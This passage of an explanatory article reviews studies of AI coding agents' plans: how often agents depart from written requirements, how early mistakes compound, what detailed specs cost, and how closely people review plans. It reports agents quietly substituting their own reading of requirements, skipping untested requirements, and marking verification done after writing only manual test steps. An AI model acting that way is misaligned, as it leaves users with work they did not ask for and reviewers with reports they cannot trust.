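| A weaker version is enough | The limit of three links an hour starts again whenever the server restarts | 19 | 32 |
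| The requirement conflicts with another | The reply to a fourth request differs for real accounts, which reveals that they exist | 13 | 23 |

GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The agents wrote these reports before coding, when they were sometimes still undecided, and two other AI models did most of the labelling, so the figures don't measure how often the finished code broke a requirement. Asking for such choices may also have led the agents to report some that would not have affected the code. Still, the agents were often prepared to depart from the text.

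SatisFix, the method that elicited the reports, also reduced the failures. Just before the agent starts coding, it receives a message falsely presented as coming from the people who wrote the task and may revise it. The message asks where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it chose, and why. The next message corrects the claim about who sent it and says the task hasn't changed. The agent then has to list the alternatives, check each reported choice against the task's text, and decide whether to keep it.

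Over four runs, SatisFix raised the share of tasks solved from 44.25% to 50.22% with GPT-5.6-Luna, from 53.32% to 57.08% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42.26% to 47.79% with Qwen3.8-27B. Having the agent review its own output helped less. Self-Refine, a widely used method of this kind, reached 46.24% with GPT-5.6-Luna at more than twice the cost of SatisFix.

The wording of the question mattered. When Wang and Zhang left out the adviser role and asked the agent directly whether it had departed from the task, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 43.4% of the tasks, the same as with no intervention. They attribute this to the agent having accepted its own reason, which leaves it no mistake to report, while an adviser on the text does have one. The comparison rests on one run, and the difference from the full SatisFix method is seven tasks out of 113. When DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more such choices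 in a task, it did worse with SatisFix than without it (44.4% against 54.2%).

Plan C's 86% coverage describes the plan, and may not hold for the code written after a person approves it. A reviewer can check that code against a rule in the plan, but the agent may have followed its own version of the rule.

### Early mistakes under later tasks

Most projects involve more than one plan, and each new task starts from the code the last one left, including every choice the agent made there. Suppose the agent stores password reset tokens unhashed, and a later task adds a button that resends the same link. The button needs the original token, so a team that later wants to store only hashes has to change both features.

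Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how an unnoticed early mistake affects later work. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the work after each request, but the agent never saw the results. The requests were fairly detailed, with a median of 493 words.

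The ten models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5; GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol; GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash; and Kimi K3. On average, they finished 51% of the chains with every test passing, ranging from 39.2% for Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Opus 5.5. They finished only 39% without missing a request or breaking earlier work along the way. But they completed about 95% of requests when each one started from the developers' own code.

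Requests failed more often when earlier ones had already failed. With no failed requests beneath it, Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of its next requests, and with three or more on 61.1%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 93.9% and 69.1%. Some of that drop has another cause, because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta checked this by having three models attempt the same requests from the developers' code:

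| Model | Failure rate from the developers' code | Failure rate after the model's own unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 clearly did worse when the code they were building on contained a mistake. The difference for Fable 5 could be chance. When the agents' earlier work had passed every test, they built on it almost as well as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point, so their way of writing code wasn't the main problem.

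An agent that starts a fresh conversation can also lose the reasons for an earlier choice. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol had to change some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", concluded that there was none, and redesigned them. The agent had added the decorators itself in request 8, and two of that request's tests failed after the redesign. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where a request broke passing tests, the agent broke behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain.

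The agents' own tests did little to predict whether their code would pass the hidden tests. Agents failed the hidden tests on 8.3% of the requests they submitted after passing their own tests, compared with 8.6% of all requests. When asked to judge finished code, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Outside feedback helped more. When the agent was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more of the earlier tests.

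These figures count requests that failed tests, not open decisions. An AI model that re-ran disputed failures attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to tests that were stricter than the written request or contradicted it. The agent's guess may have been acceptable in many of those cases. The labels are only indicative, since two AI judges agreed on just over half of a smaller sample, but they suggest that perhaps one failure in six is weak evidence of the agent's judgement.

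### Planning without the question that mattered

Such choices should come up in plan mode. Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) compares plan mode with the default mode, in which the agent starts work at once. The researcher gave the same prompt to Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude, Composer 2.5 in Cursor and GPT 5.5 in Codex, once in each mode. The prompt described a small portal with several user roles, where users can log in, reset their passwords, upload files, search documents and comment. In plan mode, the researcher always chose the option the agent recommended.

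All six versions let any logged-in user open other people's documents. The prompt did not specify who should be able to see them, and the agents never raised the question during planning, though they did raise matters such as the database layer, the user interface framework and hosting. The researcher found "no meaningful correlation" between plan mode and safer code.

In the password reset of the same apps, the agents unevenly settled several of the ten decisions in the running example. Login tokens here are the strings that keep a user logged in.

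| Model | Default mode | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The reset link had a faulty address and didn't work | The app limited requests to sensitive login pages |
| Composer 2.5 | Login tokens still worked after a password reset | The agent first picked a mail library version with a known serious flaw |
| GPT 5.5 | The server's reply contained the live reset token unless someone had set the app to production mode | Older reset tokens still worked after a new one went out, and nothing limited the number of requests |

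With GPT 5.5, plan mode removed an obvious fault but introduced less obvious ones, and with Composer 2.5 the result was worse overall. The planned version used a fixed, guessable secret to sign login tokens if nobody had configured one, so an attacker could pose as an administrator. The outdated mail library never reached the app, because a security tool the researcher had added blocked its installation and the agent switched to a newer version.

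Six single runs can't establish how plan mode performs in general. A review tool running Sonnet 5, which was also one of the tested models, found most of the faults. The article also contradicts itself about whether Sonnet 5's default version had certain protections, so the comparison involving that version is unreliable. The researcher accepted every recommendation, so the test describes a user who approves whatever the agent proposes. A reviewer who asked about document access could have had a different result.

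The missing access rule is harder to classify than the guessable secret, which nobody would want. Datadog Security Labs treats the missing rule as the most serious flaw in the group, but a small company might want a portal for searching and commenting on documents to be open to all staff. The request fits either reading. Two of the default-mode apps did check who owned a document before deleting it, so the agents were able to take ownership into account.

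*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats a behaviour missing from the task description as implied if most models implement it anyway, so an agent that leaves it out is at fault. If most models leave it out, the method treats the description as underspecified and doesn't count the failure against the agent. By this rule the agents are not at fault, because none of the six apps restricted documents to their owners. However, six apps from three models are weak evidence of what most models do.

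The rule is less useful for deciding what a real portal needs. *TestJack* acknowledges that agents may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour that no test checks. When most models omit the same requirement, it can therefore look like an open question even though the answer is clear. Datadog Security Labs suggests adding a constraint to the plan, such as a line making documents visible only to their owner. The researcher didn't rerun the six builds with that line, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped.

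## What a more detailed plan costs and saves the agent

The access rule missing from those six portals would have taken one line of the plan, which an agent can read for a tiny fraction of a cent. Settling every consequential decision takes more text, which somebody has to write first. In return, the agent may search less, deliberate less and repair fewer wrong guesses. Whether this saves more work than the extra text adds depends on the task and on what the text contains.

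### Where the money goes

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. An agent works in turns. On each turn, the harness (the program, such as Claude Code, that connects the model to files and commands) sends the model the instructions, the plan and the conversation so far. The model replies with some reasoning and its next action. So on a long task, the model reads the same plan dozens of times.

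Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, a benchmark from the vendor PointFive, express the cost of a run as a sum over all these requests:

cost = sum over requests of (new input + cached input + input stored in the cache + output, each × its own price) + any charges for tools

Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and kept, so reading it again costs much less. Output, which includes the model's reasoning, usually has the highest price. More detail in a plan can push the total up or down:

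| Source of cost | How detail can raise it | How detail can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent explores and writes more before approval | Some of that exploring replaces later searches |
| Rereading the plan | Every turn includes the longer text | – |
| Searching the code | A wrong file name sends the agent to the wrong place | A correct one spares it the search |
| Reasoning | A doubtful hint gives it more to work out | It has fewer options to weigh |
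| Rework | It builds a step that turns out not to fit, then undoes it | It makes fewer wrong guesses |

Rereading the plan is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose a million tokens cost $3 as new input, $0.30 as cached input and $15 as output. A 2,000-token plan costs 3 cents to write, and rereading it on each of 40 turns adds about 3 cents. A single turn in which the agent rereads 60,000 cached tokens and writes 1,500 new ones costs 4 cents, so at these hypothetical prices the plan pays for itself if it saves two turns. This estimate leaves out the exploring the agent does before writing the plan, which may cost more than the plan itself.

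Weinberger and Hozez's results also suggest that a plan's cost depends mostly on the work it asks for and little on its length. They ran Claude Sonnet 5 and six open-weight models on 24 small coding tasks and varied the wording of the request, for 4,644 valid runs. Repeating the requirements word for word made almost no difference to the models' reasoning. Claude Code sends about 16,000 to 20,000 tokens of its own instructions and tool descriptions with even a trivial prompt, so the user's text was less than 1% of the input. But one sentence asking the models to propose and compare several approaches multiplied their reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, and they solved no more tasks.

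### What happens when parts of a spec go missing

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured how an agent's bill changes as a specification loses detail. The five tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, where tests show whether a repair works. Smékal described each bug in twelve ways:

- a full spec with eight sections modelled on Spec Kit's template: header, user story, acceptance scenarios, edge cases, functional requirements, key entities, success criteria and assumptions;
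- seven versions that each left out one part;
- one version with only the header and user story, and one with only the header, requirements and success criteria;
- the raw output of the failing tests;
- the finished repair, with an instruction to apply it.

Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three settings of thinking effort (low, high and max), for a total of 5 × 12 × 3 × 15 = 2,700 runs. The version containing the repair cost 5% to 19% as much as the full spec. It served as a check, and the comparisons below exclude it.

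| Removed from the full spec | Change in cost | 90% interval for cost | Change in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the user story | +29.7% | +5.1% to +58.7% | +16.4% |
| Everything except requirements and success criteria | +26.4% | −2.8% to +62.6% | +16.0% |
| Acceptance scenarios | +11.6% | −5.3% to +32.3% | +7.0% |
| User story and acceptance scenarios | +10.3% | −8.8% to +34.2% | +7.3% |
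| Functional requirements | −2.4% | −11.8% to +5.8% | −0.6% |
| Edge cases | −2.6% | −9.5% to +4.3% | −1.4% |
| Assumptions | −3.1% | −9.9% to +5.1% | −0.4% |
| Key entities | −3.3% | −9.2% to +2.8% | −1.6% |
| Success criteria | −5.4% | −12.7% to +2.4% | −1.6% |

Cutting the spec to a bare user story made the runs almost a third more expensive, because the agent needed more turns to find the missing information. Removing any one of five sections made no measurable difference. Acceptance scenarios were the only section whose removal on its own clearly added turns.

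In one task, the data library xarray silently changed the number type of some data when a user rearranged it. The acceptance scenarios gave a starting type, an operation and the type that should result. The success criteria said nearly the same thing in one sentence, yet removing them had no measurable effect. Smékal concludes that what matters is being concrete about the cases that must pass. The scenarios for this task also included a few lines of runnable code with the expected result, so part of the benefit may come from giving the agent a ready-made test. The results for raw test output also support this conclusion. At low effort, it was the cheapest description on four of the five tasks, although it was longer than the full spec on three. Worked examples similarly mattered for quality in Chacón Sartori's experiment.

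Missing detail had less effect at higher effort settings. Without the acceptance scenarios, the agent needed 20.1% more turns at low effort, 4.5% more at high and 2.1% more at max. Smékal suggests that at max effort the model reasons at length whatever the description contains, so including the scenarios saves it little. But raising the effort from low to max increased the average cost of a run from about 12 cents to 56 cents, far more than any cut to the spec did. Someone who wants a smaller bill should probably consider the effort setting before the length of the plan.

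Shortening the input would not have saved much either. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens in these runs but 51.1% of the cost, while new input made up 13.4% of the cost.

### How far the 29.7% goes

Cutting the spec to the user story raised the cost by 13% to 24% on four tasks and by 115% on the xarray task, which has a large influence on an average of only five tasks. The evidence also looks weaker at the more common 95% confidence level than at the 90% Smékal uses. At 95%, the interval for the 29.7% average increase runs from −0.3% to +66.8%, and the interval for the extra turns without acceptance scenarios also just includes zero.

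A developer would hardly notice an effect of this size in daily work. Repeated runs with the same description typically varied in cost by a factor of about 1.34, and no description reduced that variation.

The experiment also could not show much about whether detail helps the agent succeed. The solve rate did not credibly change with any cut, but four of the five tasks had a solve rate of 98% or more, which left almost no room for improvement. All five were bug fixes with a known correct result, one model did all the work, and the full specs were only 563 to 938 tokens long. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *From Plan to Action* that models may have seen SWE-bench Verified tasks during training. A model that partly remembers a fix needs less help from the description, so the experiment may understate the value of detail.

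It overstates the saving in another respect, because the cost figures leave out the cost of writing the specs. Smékal drafted them from the original bug reports with another model, Fable 5, and then edited them by hand. A developer with a vague idea for a feature has no such report to start from and would have to make the decisions first.

If a plan for a bug fix omits a detail, the agent has to look for an answer that exists somewhere in the code. But if the password reset plan omits what happens to old sessions, the code may contain no answer, and the agent may simply leave them open. That takes fewer tokens than searching or writing the code to end the sessions. Plan C would probably take more tokens to carry out than plan A because it requires more software. An agent can therefore use few tokens either because its instructions were clear or because it left out things nobody had asked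 for.

### Paying for the spec first

The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied reported that spec-driven development made agents more reliable but required more planning and review effort. This evidence comes from interviews and Reddit posts, because the spec files in public repositories don't record effort.

In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens an agent spends on its own spec. They gave agents 90 files from Google's code that had each once contained a bug. The agents saw the repaired file without its tests and had to write new ones. The researchers then put the old bug back and checked whether the new tests caught it. One agent wrote the tests directly, while the other first wrote a spec stating what must hold before each function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. Both used Gemini 3 Flash and worked on each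 file five times.

| | Tests directly | Spec first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 243.9 million | 336.7 million | +38.0% |
| Output tokens | 19.5 million | 31.0 million | +59.1% |
| Bugs caught, one run | 36.9% | 41.1% | +4.2 points |
| Bugs caught, at least once in five runs | 53.4% | 63.2% | +9.8 points |
| Tokens per distinct bug caught | 5.1 million | 5.9 million | +16.2% |

With a single run per file, the improvement was small enough to be chance. With five runs, the spec-first agent caught clearly more bugs, although it used more tokens per bug. The tokens-per-bug comparison is a little unfair to it, because later runs mostly catch bugs that earlier runs already found. Three spec-first runs would have used about 202 million tokens and caught 56.6% of the bugs, while five direct runs used 244 million and caught 53.4%. The difference in bugs caught is well within the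 margin of error, but on these figures the extra text didn't increase the tokens needed for the same result. The study covers only tests for existing code, so the 38% may not carry over to building a feature.

The benefit depended on whether the spec stated the rule that the old bug had violated. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when it did and 19.4% when it didn't. Some of that gap may arise because obvious bugs are easier both to describe and to test for. In 25 of the runs that failed because the rule was missing, the agent had mentioned a constant or a format without giving its exact value or mapping. A plan that states that reset links expire, but not after how long, has the same weakness. Tufano and colleagues' method lets a person correct the spec before the agent writes any tests, but they skipped that step in the evaluation, so their figures show what an agent gains from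 its own unreviewed spec.

Human effort is harder to measure. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at BMW in which a model turned work tickets for a mobile app into acceptance scenarios in under five minutes. Practitioners reported that this often saved a developer a full day per feature. Drafting scenarios may take little time now, but someone still has to decide how long the link should last and check that the scenarios match. *The Specification as Quality Gate* acknowledges that few researchers have measured how much effort it takes to write a specification.

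### Plans that agents follow only in part

A longer plan could produce worse code even if it is affordable. Liu and colleagues varied the plan for SWE-agent, a research harness that normally tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. They ran four models with this standard plan, with no plan, and with versions that removed, added or reordered steps. In another version, the agent received the standard plan again every five steps. They analysed 21,120 runs on real bugs.

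All four models repaired fewer bugs without a plan, but an incomplete plan could be worse than none. When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a smaller coding model, reproduced it less often than they did with no plan, and they repaired notably fewer bugs. They seem to have taken the list as complete. Plan B may face the same danger, since an agent that might have ended old sessions on its own could leave them open if a careful list of steps doesn't mention them.

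Adding sensible steps did not reliably help either. Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the project's existing tests first and again at the end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran them unprompted, and their results barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 repaired fewer bugs, probably because long test output at the start drew it away from finding the fault. Asking for a summary at the end made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1, which failed in several settings because it kept producing malformed commands.

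The standard plan could also make results worse. Each model repaired some bugs only when it had no plan, and 4 to 16 of these per model remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. Typically, the plan had told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug, but the agent wrote the test incorrectly and then spent the run trying to pass it. But repeating the plan every five steps, which requires only some extra input, improved results for all four models, so forgetting the plan may be part of the problem on long tasks.

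These plans described a general way of working that would be the same for any bug, with nothing like a rule about link lifetimes. The study is therefore more relevant to the steps in plan B than to the requirements in plan C. The four models are also much less capable than today's best.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) automatically checked whether agents carried out every step of their own plans in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. On SWE-bench Verified, most runs failed the check, and runs with longer plans failed more often.

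| Model | Followed in full, 4–5 steps | Followed in full, 6–7 steps | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.6% | 15.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3% | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 13.3% | 4.1% | 12.1% |

A longer plan has more steps to miss, and missing one is enough to fail the check. If an agent carried out each step, in order, with a probability of 74%, it would follow a plan of 4.5 steps in full 26% of the time (0.74 to the power of 4.5) and one of 6.5 steps 14% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results are close to both figures, and the same calculation roughly fits the other two models. On these coding tasks, then, the agents may have followed each step of a longer plan about as well as each step of a short one, rather than losing track of long plans. The check is also rough. It agreed only weakly with two people who judged 100 runs from a different benchmark, although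 they agreed with each other no better.

The more steps a plan has, the more likely the agent is to have skipped one, which is still a practical problem for a reviewer. A skipped step may not matter, since the agent may find a better approach once it has read the code. Having a plan at all made little difference to success in this study. With its own plan, DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired slightly fewer bugs than without one (36.0% against 38.4%), Gemma-4-26B repaired about the same number, and Qwen3.6-35B repaired somewhat more (22.3% against 17.9%). On a set of simulated household tasks, a judging model's ratings of plan quality barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded.

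The form of a plan may matter as much as its length. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 158 website tasks that agents without a separate plan had failed in all 25 attempts. One model wrote a plan as a list of subgoals, a checklist, pseudocode (steps laid out like a program) or a narrative, and a model carried it out. GPT-4.1-mini generally did best with narratives and Qwen 2.5-VL with checklists, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with several formats.

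Agents solved more tasks with narrative plans than with pseudocode in seven of the nine pairings of planner and executor, though often by only one or two tasks. That might be slight evidence against dictating every step, but the formats also differed in the order and kind of information they gave, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once across all formats and pairings, but the study can't show how much planning helped, because some of those successes may come from the many extra attempts.

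### Wrong hints and instructions to stop early

Each extra detail in a plan could also be wrong. In one task, Weinberger and Hozez asked an agent to fix a bug in a function that calculates discounts. One version of the request falsely said that the cause was probably in the test files and told the agent to start there. Across their tasks, misleading hints like this made the models reason 2.61 times as much and deliberate about four times as long before their first edit. Irrelevant information added almost no reasoning.

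A request with unclear scope increased reasoning less, by a factor of 1.44, but led to the lowest success rate in the benchmark, at 83%. A confident mistake in a plan can therefore waste money, while a missing detail can make the agent's work incorrect. File names and diagnoses are the riskiest details to include before anyone has read the code, and the agent can usually find them itself. A requirement such as a 30-minute link lifetime doesn't have this risk, because it describes what someone wants.

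Weinberger and Hozez also told agents to work economically by starting with the failing test and the likeliest files, opening others only when the evidence justified it, making the smallest sufficient change, and stopping as soon as the acceptance criteria were met. This did no measurable harm on well-specified tasks, and it halved the reasoning of one model, GLM-5.2.

The instruction to stop early backfired on a task with an ambiguous specification. A requirements file in the repository would have cleared up the ambiguity, but the agents given the instruction didn't consult it. Their code failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, while agents without the instruction had no such failures in five runs. With so few runs the difference could be chance, but it is plausible that the instruction kept the agents from reading the file. Weinberger and Hozez recommend pairing any request for efficiency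 with an explicit instruction to inspect the repository when the specification is incomplete.

Plan B would need that addition, because an agent told to stop early could finish without opening a file that held the company's rules on sessions and link lifetimes.

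## What a more detailed plan costs the reviewer

The 2,000-token plan from the earlier price example is roughly 1,500 words long, and having an agent write and reread it costs about 6 cents. A person reading 100 words a minute needs 15 minutes for it. If their time costs $60 an hour, that is $15, or about 250 times as much. The person's reading is also easier to skip, because one click approves a plan whether or not anyone has read it.

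### Why a written decision can go unreviewed

Coverage counts a decision as settled once the plan states it, but the reviewer has had a say in it only if they noticed the statement, understood it and knew enough to object.

Plan C for the password reset makes the decision easy to notice and understand. "A reset link works for 30 minutes" is one of six short rules, and anyone who has reset a password can follow it. In a longer, more technical plan, the same decision might appear as `RESET_TTL=1800` in a table of settings. Some readers would skip that line, and others would not know that TTL stands for "time to live" or that the number is in seconds. Even a reader who works it out may not know that many of the company's customers get their email an hour late, which would be the reason to object.

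Losses at each stage compound. If a reviewer notices 80% of a plan's consequential decisions, understands 80% of those, and knows enough to judge 80% of the ones they understand, they have reviewed about 51% of the decisions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if the plan's coverage is 100%. These percentages are invented, but real reviewers surely lose some decisions at every stage. Extra length mainly makes decisions harder to notice, and implementation detail makes them harder for non-developers to understand.

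A more detailed plan does little to help a reviewer who lacks the background to object. Kellogg (2026) points out in *Plan Mode Is A Trap* that one person's electronic health record can take up more than a gigabyte. A reviewer who doesn't know this would see nothing wrong with a plan that loads the whole record at once. Kellogg thinks plan mode was supposed to bring out such facts, but in the 10 to 15 job interviews where he watched people plan with an agent, they often got stuck on which technologies to use. Job candidates have no real users to think about, so the same people might plan better at work.

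Different decisions also require different knowledge. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Zaninotto, who founded the software company Marmelab, points out that catching errors in the requirements takes a business analyst and catching errors in the design takes a developer, and doubts that many people are both. In the password reset, a customer support manager could object to a 30-minute link but probably not to unhashed reset tokens.

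### How closely people read specs

Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specs only in part or delegated the reading to other agents. Some had a different model criticise the spec, some asked a model to find gaps, and some asked whether the spec addressed their concerns. Only a few tool users and some of the tool makers read every spec in full. Those who did typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and tech leads reviewed specs together, so the habit may depend more on the workplace than on the person.

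Public repositories show even less human review. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines of specs.

The first figure, 98.3%, is weaker evidence than it seems. In the same sample, 81.5% of the spec files have only one recorded commit (a saved set of changes), and a file with one commit nearly always has one author. If both percentages cover the same files, about 9% of the specs that someone changed after the first commit have more than one author. That is still low, but higher than the 1.7% for all specs.

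Agarwal and colleagues caution that these records show limited human participation but not how closely people read specs or whether they review them elsewhere. A team may discuss a spec in a meeting or a chat, and in some repositories specs go straight into the code without the step where people would comment. A developer who reads an agent's plan in the terminal, corrects it twice and approves it leaves no comment and appears as the only author. We can therefore learn very little from the repository figures about plans that one person approves.

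A reviewer can read only part of a plan without being careless. One of the tool makers argued that a spec's problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what the person wants, while the rest is mostly background for the agent. Someone who reads only the six rules in plan D and skips the five steps taken from plan B misses one consequential decision, the mail library. But partial reading works only if the reader can tell the parts apart, and most specs in public repositories mix requirements with implementation detail.

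Leaving the reading to another agent is riskier. A second model can find a contradiction or an unsafe default, but it doesn't know whether the company wants a 30-minute link or a one-day link unless somebody has told it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that delegating the review removes the only point where a person decides what the software should do. They add that if one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will then pass. Some of their interviewees therefore insisted that an agent must not review its own work.

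### Three developers who read everything

Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried the spec-driven tools Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025 and described them in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories (short statements of what some kind of user wants) with 16 acceptance criteria. One story required a function to "handle edge cases gracefully". This gives the reviewer more to read without settling anything, because it doesn't name an edge case or specify what should happen in it.

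Böckeler used Spec Kit to try to add a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. The tool created many files that repeated each other and the existing code. She never finished the feature, and estimated that she could have built it with an ordinary coding agent in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output. She concluded that she would rather review code than all those files.

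Reading the plan also gave her less control than she expected. During planning, the agent wrote accurate notes about classes that already existed in the code. It later mistook the notes for descriptions of new classes and created all of them again. A reviewer could have confirmed that the notes were correct and still ended up with duplicate classes.

Zaninotto cites another developer who used Spec Kit to show the current date in a time-tracking app and got 8 files with 1,300 lines of text. Zaninotto found such documents full of repetition and imaginary corner cases, with basic mistakes hidden in "expert-sounding prose". His main objection is that developers have to review code twice, first in the technical part of the spec before approving it, and again when the code is finished. In the date example, the agent also ticked off the task of verifying its work after writing instructions for testing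 by hand instead of automated tests.

Only one of these trials, published by the consultancy Scott Logic, includes times. One of the firm's developers had built an app to record his son's go-kart races. He deleted the roughly 1,000 lines of code that manage race tracks and rebuilt that part in two steps with Spec Kit, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. He compared this with his usual method of giving the agent short requests and reviewing the code after each one.

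| | Spec Kit, managing tracks | Spec Kit, using the phone's location | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's working time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Text to review | 2,577 lines | 2,262 lines | None |
| Code | 689 lines | About 300 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Reviewing and testing | 3.5 hours | About 2 hours | 24 minutes |

Spec Kit took about 14 times as much of his attention for about the same amount of code. The extra reading did not prevent an obvious bug. The app failed when he first started it because one form never loaded the list of tracks.

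In the first step, he read and adjusted the spec in 15 minutes. The spec was useful because it listed the need to convert the existing race records to the new format, which he called "quite insightful". That decision is consequential because it affects stored data. He then spent two hours on the files from the planning step. One described a module of the program at four times the length of the module itself. Another contained 406 lines of research, including the reasons for choosing a design library that every other page of the app already used. He wasn't sure he was supposed to read these files. Without them, the first step would have needed an hour and a half of review, still several times his usual amount.

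All three accounts come from people whose annoyance gave them reason to write, and all concern small features, where the overhead of a fixed process is largest. None measured whether the specs prevented later errors. The Scott Logic developer had built the feature before, so he had already made most of the decisions a plan could have raised. Zaninotto concedes that specs help agents stay on task and occasionally reveal a case the developer had missed.

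### How long 1,300 lines take to read

Suppose a team decides that nobody should have to read more than 1,500 words, or spend more than 15 minutes reading, before approving a plan. The two limits are equivalent at 100 words a minute, a pace that leaves some time to look things up in the code.

The 1,300 lines for the date display are harder to convert into reading time, because such files contain many headings, blank lines and short list items. At an average of five words a line, they contain 6,500 words and take 65 minutes to read. At ten words a line, they would take more than two hours. The Scott Logic developer's pace supports the lower estimate. He got through 230 lines in 15 minutes and 2,067 lines in two hours, or 15 to 17 lines a minute. At that pace, 1,300 lines take 75 to 85 minutes.

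| Text | Length | Time at 100 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C for the password reset | About 50 words | Half a minute |
| Sample plan from Anthropic's course | About 60 words | Just over half a minute |
| Median spec in public projects, leaving out OpenSpec's records of changes | 673 words | 7 minutes |
| Average agent plan in public repositories | 876 words | 9 minutes |
| Median Spec Kit spec, without its plan and task list | 1,286 words | 13 minutes |
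| Longest agent plan in public repositories | 5,227 words | 52 minutes |
| Spec Kit files for the date display | About 6,500 words (assumed) | 65 minutes |

A reviewer can get through most single documents within a 15-minute limit. Review exceeds that limit when a tool produces several documents for one change, as Spec Kit does, and the reviewer has to guess which of them matter.

A longer plan also spreads its decisions further apart. Plan C contains six consequential decisions in about 50 words. If someone spread all seven from the password reset over 6,500 words, the reader would meet one about every nine minutes. The date display may involve only one decision that matters, whose time zone the app uses, because hours logged around midnight could count towards the wrong day. A reviewer would have to stay alert through an hour of text to catch it, but could have answered a single question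 about it in ten seconds.

### What a 39% rejection rate shows

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, and uses it to argue that approving each action has become a reflex for many users.

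The contrast is good evidence that people do something other than click "approve" when they see a plan, though part of the contrast has other causes. Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, so the low rejection rate is partly justified. People also see plans less often than permission requests, and usually because they asked for one.

The figure doesn't show whether people reject plans for the right reasons, because Anthropic doesn't say what users objected to. Someone who sends plan B back three times over a table name before approving it has rejected 75% of the plans they saw, but its six open decisions may still be open. Someone who sends it back once to ask what happens to old sessions has a lower rejection rate but higher coverage.

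One way to test whether reviewers catch the right things is to show them a known mistake, as Anthropic did with permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people stop reading as they see more requests. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than they would at work. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its automatic check does better.

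The post describes no equivalent test for plans, but one would be easy to design. For example, a researcher could add a line to a plan saying that reset links stay valid forever, then count how many reviewers reject the plan because of it. Running the test with a 50-word plan and a 5,000-word plan would show directly how length affects reviewers' ability to catch the flaw.

### The 40-line trial

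In March 2026, Anthropic tested shorter plans on some Claude Code users without telling them. A developer building a tool to display plans found the test in the program's code. The surviving details come mainly from an unsigned article, *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, which describes four versions of the planning instructions. The strictest limited a plan to 40 lines and banned prose paragraphs and sections on context and background. If a plan was still too long, the model had to "delete prose, not file paths".

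The developer's blog post led to a long discussion on Hacker News, where the main complaint was about the secrecy. Users paying for a professional tool wanted notice and a way to opt out, while others replied that software companies run such tests all the time. Some also defended the longer plans. One commenter used plan mode for almost everything because there were often several possible approaches and they only sometimes agreed with Claude's choice. Another would have accepted shorter plans if they explained what Claude was about to do and why.

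The Anthropic engineer who ran the trial replied in the same discussion that the planning instructions had hardly changed since older versions of Claude, and that newer models could succeed with much less direction. The engineer hypothesized that with shorter plans, users would hit their usage limits less often and the work would turn out about the same. A few thousand people received the strictest version. Early results showed little effect on the limits, so the engineer ended the trial.

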